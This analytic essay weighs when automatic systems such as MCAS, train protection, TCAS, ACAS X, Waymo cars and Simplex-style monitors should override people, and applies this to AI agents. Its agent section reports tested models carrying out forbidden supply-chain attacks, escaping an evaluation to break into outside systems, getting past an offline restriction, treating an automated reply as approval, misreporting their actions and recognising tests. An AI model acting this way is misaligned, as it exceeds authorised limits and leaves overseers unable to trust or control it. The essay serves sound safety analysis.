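| A situation outside the specification | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More authority than the function needs | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
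| No safe state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it had led to a launch | Yes, for the grid |
| The same fault in every copy | Yes | Yes | In many | Unclear | In many |

Adding a second sensor helps, but designers must decide what the machine does when the two disagree. If two independent sensors each give a wrong reading once in 100 occasions, a machine that acts only when both agree will act wrongly once in 10,000 occasions, but it will fail to act when needed about once in 50. The A320's rule required both landing gears to register the landing, which made deployment in flight very unlikely but could delay it on the runway. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function that the aircraft cannot do without needs at least three sensors, so that the machine can identify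 the faulty one.

Two sensors are also less independent than they look. Engineers often estimate β, the share of failures that affect both at once. If each sensor fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p = 0.001 and no shared failures, that probability is one in a million. If a tenth of failures are shared, it rises to about one in 10,000. After the Fort Totten collision, technicians found the same kind of oscillation in 208 of the Metro's track circuits, although only eight needed correction. Unlike a driver's lapse, which usually affects one train, a design fault can be present in every train or aircraft of the same type.

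MCAS had far more authority than it needed. It was meant to adjust how the aircraft handled near a stall, but repeated commands could move the stabiliser far enough to cause a dive. Boeing's revision allows one activation each time the angle of attack becomes high, and keeps the stabiliser from moving so far that the pilots can't control the pitch with the column. Such limits protect against unforeseen faults because they restrict what the machine can do whatever its sensors read.

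The Iberian blackout shows that a safe state for one plant may not be safe for the grid. A solar plant is safe when disconnected, just as a train is safe when stopped, but the grid needs enough plants to stay connected, and the result can be disastrous if hundreds disconnect within seconds. A designer who considers only the harm a mistaken disconnection would do to one plant will set the protection to disconnect too readily.

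### Whether known remedies are enough

Defenders of automatic authority can reply that these were mostly design faults that engineers know how to correct. The changes to MCAS support this, as does a change to the A320. Later A320s partly extend the spoilers once one landing gear is compressed and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. This reduces lift and presses the other wheels onto the runway, and full braking follows. After an accident caused by a machine, engineers can correct every copy of it, whereas retraining one pilot does not help the next.

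In 2005, two pairs of Metro trains nearly collided near Rosslyn station because a track circuit had failed to detect stopped trains. Metro engineers developed a better test, which would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed four years later was familiar with it. The manufacturer knew that its circuits could oscillate but considered this harmless.

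Engineers can make a false warning like the one in 1983 less likely, for example by comparing satellites that view the same area from different angles. But if a government gave the system authority to launch, a false launch could not be undone and might start the war the system was meant to deter. In the decision rule for choosing between a warning and an override, F, the harm of a wrong intervention, would be about as large as L, the harm of the attack. The benefit of a correct launch would be much smaller than L, because retaliation does not stop missiles already on their way.

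Even if a correct launch did prevent the whole harm, false launches would have to be rarer than real attacks for the system to do more good than harm. If the daily chance of a real attack were an arbitrary figure of 1 in 100,000, the system would have to average fewer than one false launch in about 274 years. Nobody could show by experience that it met this standard, because 95% confidence that an event has a daily probability below p requires about 3/p days without the event. Here that is 300,000 days, or more than 800 years.

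Supporters of automatic retaliation could answer that it deters attacks by guaranteeing a response, even if the attack kills the leadership. But it deters only an enemy who believes in the system, while a false launch is a danger either way. The reply about known remedies therefore works only for machines whose mistakes a society can survive and learn from, and this system's first serious mistake could destroy the society.

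Petrov's decision is weaker evidence for human judgement than it may seem, since he was unsure and a different officer might have reported an attack. The case better shows the value of a system that left people time to check the warning against other evidence before anyone did something irreversible.

### Corrections that leave no record

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. The captain noticed the aircraft trimming itself nose-down and moved the cut-out switches, and the crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. In the maintenance log, he reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a pressure warning, but not the automatic trimming. Engineers cleaned some components, got satisfactory results from ground tests, and returned the aircraft to service. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP)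 en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) links the incomplete log entry to the failure to repair the fault.

Hardly anyone would have heard of the first flight if the aircraft had not crashed the next morning. Petrov's false alarm also stayed unknown to the public until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. He said that his superiors reprimanded him for leaving the log blank that night. At Rosslyn, stored data showed that the track circuit had been faulty since at least 1988, 17 years before the near-collisions.

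Accident records undercount the mistakes of machines that operators can correct. If a machine makes N dangerous interventions and operators correct a share q of them, the number of accidents is N(1 − q). Ten accidents could result from 100 dangerous interventions of which operators corrected 90%, or from 1,000 of which they corrected 99%. If a designer turned the soft override into a hard one, which operators can't correct, the same faults would cause 100 accidents in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

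Observations of routine flights can partly fill this gap. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit of an ordinary flight and records the problems that arise and how the crew deals with them, on the understanding that nobody will punish the pilots. A working group of US regulators and industry drew on such audits in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) and estimated that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA combined this estimate with ten years of accident statistics and calculated that pilots had managed a malfunction more than 157,000 times for every accident that involved human error.

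The NASA ratio helps correct the common claim that people cause most accidents, but it overstates how much pilots contribute to safety. Many malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the crew had ignored them. The count also includes every kind of equipment fault, so it does not measure how often pilots correct an automatic system that is acting wrongly.

Records can also be biased in the machine's favor because they can miss cases where a person corrected its error. Many automatic systems, such as Auto GCAS, record their own interventions, but a pilot who disconnects a malfunctioning autopilot may leave only a trace in flight data that nobody examines. Human errors can go unrecorded too, since a driver who brakes after a warning may never report the lapse that caused it.

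### Loss of practice

Operators can correct a machine only if they still have the skill to do its work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they regard the operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Experiments had already shown that even motivated people cannot monitor effectively for much more than half an hour when little happens. Taking over is even harder, because manual skill fades without use and the operator usually has to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

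Bainbridge applied the same argument to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has only been watching must first work out what state the plant is in, and may have to act before finishing. She also noted that the automated plants of her time relied on staff who had learned by controlling processes manually, which later generations would not have done. The most reliable automation, which seldom needs human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training.

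Later evidence supports her claims about knowledge more than those about manual skill. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning remained mostly sound, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures. The study is small, but the difficulty with recognising failures matters here because an operator must recognise a failure before cancelling a wrong intervention.

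Bainbridge's argument applies mainly to machines that perform the whole task. A train driver with ATP still drives every day, and an F-16 pilot may never experience an automatic recovery, so neither loses much practice to the override. The 737 MAX crews faced a different problem because they had never been able to practise against MCAS. Simulator training could have provided that practice, but only if Boeing had disclosed the function and the simulators had reproduced its failures.

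After the Fort Totten collision, the Washington Metro ran its trains manually for about 15 years and began returning to automatic operation in December 2024. Manual driving kept operators in practice, but it could not fix a circuit that failed to detect trains.

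## Whether this record supports giving AI systems authority

TCAS and automatic train protection (ATP) are no better than people at flying or driving in general. Five other properties made them fit to override people, and each can serve as a test for a newer machine:

1. One specified function. Designers can state exactly what the machine is for, so investigators can tell whether it did it.
2. Bounded actions. ATP can only brake, and TCAS can only command a change of vertical speed.
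3. A safe state or, where none exists, a manoeuvre that the machines coordinate with each other.
4. A testable failure rate. The machine behaves the same way in tests as in service, and engineers can run enough tests to count its failures.
5. No aims beyond the function. The machine does not take actions directed at any other result.

This list comes from comparing the machines that worked with those that failed, and no published standard contains it. MCAS on the 737 MAX failed the test of bounded actions, and the protection on Iberian solar plants failed the test of a safe state for the grid. The Washington Metro's train control passed most of the tests and people still died because of it, so passing them is a reason to consider giving a machine authority but does not guarantee that it will work.

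| Test | ACAS X | Waymo's driverless cars | General-purpose AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specified function | Yes | Yes, but a broad one | No |
| Bounded actions | Yes | Yes | Only while outside restrictions hold |
| Safe state or coordinated manoeuvre | Coordinated manoeuvre | Usually, by stopping | Sometimes, but stopping an agent does not undo its actions |
| Testable failure rate | Largely, by simulation | Yes, except for the rarest crashes | No single rate |
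| No aims beyond the function | Yes | Apparently | No |

### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they used a computer to work out the commands by numerical optimisation and store the result in a table. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that they model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is. The state consists of a few numbers, such as the height difference, the aircraft's vertical speeds and the time to closest approach. The actions are the available resolution advisories (RAs). A collision carries a very high penalty and an unnecessary command a low one.

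The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it knows the cost of every state, and works backwards. With t steps left, the lowest expected cost of being in state s is

V(t, s) = the minimum over actions a of [C(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(t − 1, s′)]

C(a) is the cost of the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state.

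A small example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the height gap between two aircraft is a whole number of units, and the aircraft collide if the gap is zero at the end. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for each step under a command. Without a command, the gap stays the same half the time and otherwise grows or shrinks by one unit with equal probability, except that from zero it can only grow. A command increases the gap by one unit with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

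| Steps left | Gap 0, wait | Gap 0, command | Gap 1, wait | Gap 1, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 210 | 250 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 60 | 58 | 12 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 | 23 | 28 | 16.2 | 16.3 |

With one step left and no gap, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 for waiting and 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210 for a command. With two steps left, the computer uses the lower penalties from the row above, so the penalty for a command is 10 + 0.2 × 210 + 0.8 × 10 = 60. With four steps left, waiting has the lower penalty even though the aircraft are at the same height, because the gap may open by itself and there is still time for a command later. The three-step threshold follows from the penalties and probabilities, and no engineer chose it.

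This calculation accounts for uncertainty about what will happen next. ACAS X accounts for uncertainty about the present state when it looks up the table, by weighting each state the aircraft might be in by its probability. Suppose that one step before the end there is a 10% chance that the gap is zero and a 90% chance that it is two. Waiting has an expected cost of 50 and issuing a command has an expected cost of 30, so the command is better, even though no command is needed in the most likely state.

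According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the real table contains scores for 16 possible advisories and for "clear of conflict", which means that no action is necessary. The system interpolates between the table's grid points. The paper treats an encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may change course, and proves that under stated conditions there is always a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. Such a proof covers every case that meets its conditions, which no number of simulations can do. But it applies to a mathematical model of the encounter, and faulty sensors or a pilot who responds late can violate its conditions.

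ACAS X therefore passes the five tests about as well as TCAS. A computer generated its logic table, but the table is fixed before takeoff, the possible commands are few, and engineers can test it in as many simulated encounters as they like. People still decide how many unnecessary commands to accept to prevent one collision, which is the most important judgement.

The method works only for small problems. Five variables with ten values each give 100,000 states. A street with ten other road users, each described by two coordinates and two components of velocity, needs 40 variables and 10⁴⁰ states, far too many for a table. Companies that automate driving therefore use learned systems, which nobody can check entry by entry, so the evidence for their safety has to come mostly from how they drive.

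### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo employs the researchers and paid for the study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, the insurers' research body, provides an outside check. Waymo also publishes newer figures.

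| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | about 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Data up to | January 2025 | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Main result | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 82% fewer with any injury |
| Peer review | Yes | Not yet | No |

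Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those that caused an injury were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Serious injuries are less common, so the estimates for them are less certain. Waymo's newest estimate, a 95% reduction, implies about three serious-injury crashes where its benchmark predicts 58. If the benchmark is exact, the interval runs from about 85% to 99%. Smart Cities Dive reports that the IIHS study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes, so the interval for the 68% reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

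These intervals account only for chance, and the choice of benchmark may matter more. Human drivers do not report many of their crashes, whereas Waymo must report even very minor ones. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

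Teoh and colleagues instead read the operators' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They classed only 22% of the 736 incidents, from several companies, as definitely or possibly reportable. These judgements are subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one. Like Waymo's own researchers, they had to rely on Waymo's published mileage.

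The two methods can give very different results for the same city. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries, while Carrier Management (2026) gives the IIHS result as 35% fewer reportable crashes. In Austin, Waymo's figure is 84% fewer and the IIHS figure is 4% more, though the IIHS sample there was small. All these figures may be right, because the studies cover different years and different kinds of crashes. Any single percentage for Waymo's safety therefore depends on the definition of a crash.

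Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of federal crash reports from all operators, found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. Jang calculates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. But it cannot explain the results for people outside the car. Waymo counts seven crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by its benchmark.

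A further objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

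Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they have operated. They provide little evidence about fatal crashes. The federal data for the IIHS study period contain no fatal crashes involving any operator's driverless or supervised test cars. But if human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show a lower rate with 95% confidence.

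The record also covers only Waymo. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and had only six of the 14 driving skills tested. Like Waymo's system, it has one function and bounded actions, so those properties are not enough to show that a driving system is safe without a measured failure rate.

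A stopped car is usually in a safe state, but the maneuver that gets it there can do harm. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

Even a perfect record of driving alone would not show that an AI system should override a human driver. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, so the data contain no disagreements between driver and machine. If a driver and an AI system shared control, the system would have to be right when they disagreed, and the driver might be objecting because of something the system had missed. The record supports letting Waymo's system do all the driving on familiar roads, which avoids the question of who has final authority inside the car.

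### General-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by using software tools such as a browser or a command line. It has no single function, so the same agent may write code for one task and search a company's records for the next. It can do almost anything that its tools and passwords allow.

In 2026 several agents acted outside the limits people had set for them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise before its release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after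 AISI clarified the scope in the instructions.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this behaviour, so the 29.2% does not predict what customers would see. The model may also have detected signs that its environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber evaluation took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports 19 separate instances and no known real-world harm. The same month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had escaped an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

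In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding what she called laziness, meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). ATP has no such trade-off, because making it brake more reliably gives it no new ways to act.

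OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. According to its safety report, quoted in the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether the model acts as intended, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

However, OpenAI says its tests overall show that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of these tests, a simulation with 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's behaviour led to 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 73.

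That is one flag in about 1,600 tasks for a model that completed a forbidden attack in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. Both results may be accurate, because the two tests measured different behaviour in different settings. But no single failure rate describes the model, and even the ranking of the two models depends on the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Reliability is even harder to establish for a model that can recognise tests, because it may behave differently in service.

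These agents took actions directed at results their operators had not authorised, which is enough to fail the test of having no aims beyond the function, whether or not software can want things. On this evidence, general-purpose agents fail at least three of the five tests, and the success of TCAS and ATP does not support letting such agents override an operator.

### Whether human final authority improves an AI system's decisions

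If an AI system is not fit to have final authority, the obvious alternative is to let it advise a person who makes the decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from a combination would beat one from the better of the two alone about 44% of the time.

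The average combines gains from adding the AI where people did better alone with losses from adding a person where the AI did better alone. Combinations also produced losses in decision-making tasks, and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The less favourable result is the relevant one here because an override is a decision.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, also finds a shortfall, which it estimates at 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the larger figure does not show that combinations have become worse. The agents also selected the studies and extracted the numbers with little human involvement, and any mistakes they made would affect the result.

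A person with final authority can make a good system's decisions worse. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 of 100 decisions and a person working alone in 85. The person reverses 60% of the system's wrong decisions but also 10% of its correct ones. This corrects 3 of the 5 wrong decisions and reverses 9.5 of the 95 correct ones, so together they are right in 88.5, which is better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. To match the system's accuracy, the person would have to be 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one.

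But counting correct decisions gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a wrong decision by the system does 50 times as much harm as a needless reversal. In 100 decisions, the system alone makes 5 wrong ones, which do 5 × 50 = 250 units of harm. With the person in charge, 2 wrong decisions and 9.5 needless reversals do about 110, so the person lowers accuracy but cuts the harm by more than half. Although the meta-analyses refute the assumption that adding a person can only help, they therefore do not refute Billings's argument that people should be able to stop a machine, because that argument concerned rare and serious failures.

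Most of the experiments also asked people to make a decision in each case, whereas the operator of an automated system may have to step in once a year. Vigilance, practice and response time then matter more. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past a restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had final authority throughout, but an agent can take thousands of actions in that time.

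Asking for approval before each important action might solve this, but only if a person answers. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often requested permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

### Simple monitors over learned controllers

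Engineers can also let a simple machine override a complicated one. In the Simplex architecture, a learned or otherwise unverified controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the controller's next command could lead to danger, and if so, hands control to a backup that engineers have shown to be safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to engineers who wanted to try new controllers on safety-critical systems without risking an accident.

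The monitor needs a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can always keep the system safe. It allows a command only if every state the command could produce before the next check is recoverable. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, whatever the learned controller does.

For example, a learned controller might be driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 8 m/s², the monitor checks ten times a second, and the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car covers 2 m before the next check and reaches 20.3 m/s, then needs another 25.8 m to stop. The monitor must therefore take over unless the obstacle is at least 27.8 m away. This distance does not depend on how the learned controller works or why it might accelerate.

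This is the calculation behind ATP's braking curve, with the train driver as the unverified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance in the same terms, with its roll and pull-up as the backup. It notes that the main controller can be a human pilot or a neural network. The record of fixed protection systems thus supports letting them override AI systems at least as strongly as it supports letting them override people. It offers much less support for using a learned system as the monitor.

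Newer versions relax some requirements of the original design, in which the backup kept control for good once it had taken over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues developed a way to return control to the learned controller and to retrain it so that it needs the backup less often. They tried it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the backup controller safe beforehand. A monitor checks each escape plan as the backup produces it and, if the plan fails, uses the last one that passed. In simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide.

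*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to the large general-purpose models now entering robots and vehicles. It separates the model's capability from its authority. The model proposes actions, but it has authority only while the monitor can justify it. The guarantee holds within a defined operating envelope, such as a range of speeds and road conditions.

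It fails outside that envelope. If ice halves the car's braking to 4 m/s², a monitor still set for 8 m/s² will let the car hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 52 km/h. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same learned vision system as the controller, neither will detect a pedestrian whom that system misses, much as the stationary train at Fort Totten was missing from the data used to control the train behind it. Where no safe state exists, as on a power grid, there may be no backup to hand over to. A cautious monitor will also often take over when the controller would have managed without it.

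For general-purpose agents, it is hard even to define the recoverable states. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance from physics, but they have no equation that a monitor could use to check whether an email or a change to a program is within what the user authorised. A second AI model could make that judgement, but it would be another learned system without a known failure rate.

Simple limits are still possible, such as denying an agent a network connection or the power to delete files. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Such a limit works whatever the agent's reasons, but only if it leaves no way around it. The agent that reached the chatbot in September, for example, was supposed to be offline. Railways never had to design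 ATP for this problem, because a train does not search for ways around its brakes.

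## Whether blanket limits on AI authority could raise risk

Some machines with authority save lives, so a blanket limit that removed them along with the dangerous ones could do more harm than it prevented. Such a limit denies AI systems authority over a whole domain, such as the power grid or the armed forces, whatever function they perform in it. It is attractive because general-purpose AI agents fail most of the tests for overriding a person.

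### Bans, approval rules and stop rules

People use the phrase "human control" for at least three different limits.

| Limit | What the AI system may do | What people must do | When the limit works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain ban | Nothing in that domain, or only advise | Do the work themselves or with other equipment | When AI would do the work better |
| Approval rule | Propose actions | Approve each action before it happens | When there is no time to approve, or people approve without checking |
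| Stop rule | Act without asking | Watch the system and stop it if it goes wrong | When harm comes faster than people react, or stopping is dangerous |

An approval rule has the same effect as a ban when events move too fast for a person to answer. Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 up in the last second before recovery becomes impossible, and the Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the final disconnections began. A machine that had to wait for permission would have been useless in either case. An approval rule does much less harm when there is time to decide, such as when restarting a chemical plant after a fault.

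A stop rule lets the machine act quickly but relies on people to notice problems. OpenAI, for example, took about two and a half hours to stop the agent that reached a public chatbot. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complained that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea", when it brings problems of its own.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

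The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not ban AI from power grids, transport or industry. It applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. Its preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead using a scoring rule its programmer wrote.

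TCAS and automatic train protection (ATP) follow rules that engineers wrote, so they almost certainly fall outside the definition. ACAS X is harder to classify, because a computer worked out its commands by numerical optimisation. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI, but it excludes systems that only speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. Two collision-avoidance systems with the same function and very similar commands could therefore be classified differently.

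The Act's main limit on the AI systems it classes as high-risk is that people must be able to stop them. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires designers to let the people overseeing a system disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't require human approval for each action, but two people must confirm a match made by remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

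Article 14 assumes that a safe state exists, which is not always true. Its literal wording would also conflict with a hard override, such as an AI system shutting down a plant in a way nobody could interrupt, though the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" may leave room for one. The people who can stop the system need not be its operators, so a plant could give that power to a supervisor instead.

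*Annex III* of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55* excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft guidelines, lists six safety functions that bring a system within the rules. They include detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm, limiting that harm, and supervising another system that has a safety function. Tools that only improve efficiency or reduce cost are exempt.

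The strictest duties therefore fall on AI systems that protect people. These duties make sense because a faulty safety component can kill, but they also raise the cost of the systems most likely to save lives. A developer may be able to avoid them by limiting a tool to warnings. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage as not high-risk, partly because it does not act on its own. But the page classifies a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown as high-risk, though it also only informs people. This unclear boundary could encourage companies to sell systems that only warn where an override would prevent more harm.

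The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the AI Act do not directly apply to aircraft, trains and cars, which the European Union regulates under separate laws. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules about AI safety components, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Most overrides used in transport are therefore outside the Act's oversight rules, either because they are not AI or because another law covers them.

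The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, so there is no experience of how well it works.

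### Advice on industrial control and critical infrastructure

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, issued voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a person takes part in the decision. They also advise owners to make sure that each process can return to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds at which it does so. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information.

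This is close to an approval rule, but it does not cover every use of AI. The agencies' list of possible uses includes small pre-trained models in local controllers that help keep a process in a known safe state. For systems that act directly on equipment, the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and they recommend set points at which a person must intervene.

The agencies also use a much broader definition of AI than the EU does. Their definition, taken from US law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. TCAS, which recommends a climb or a descent, and ATP, which decides when to brake, both fit this definition. The agencies also describe some safety instrumented systems, which shut down an industrial process when a reading passes a limit, as AI that does not use machine learning. Their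 advice mainly addresses machine learning and language models, so it would not remove this equipment. But if a legislature used the same definition in a ban, it could unintentionally prohibit these protective systems.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of how AI could cause large-scale harm, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that AI systems should be kept out of high-risk settings until they have been shown to be safe. They single out critical infrastructure, where shutting a system down could be extremely damaging or infeasible. This is a serious weakness in stop rules, because a stop button is of little use if pressing it would black out a city. But requiring systems to be shown safe first is a demanding condition, like the conclusive proof that Billings wanted before automation could override pilots.

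Hendrycks and his colleagues also recommend using AI to detect intruders in computer networks. They therefore accept some protective uses of AI, though detecting an intruder is different from having the authority to disconnect one.

### US and Chinese statements on military AI

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this the two countries' first such statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

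The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, which leaves room for AI in early warning, targeting and communications. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Keeping the final decision human does not protect leaders from false information from a machine. Satellites with no authority to launch anything misled the Soviet warning centre in 1983.

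Later statements are broader but vaguer. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments also agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures lack enforcement or verification.

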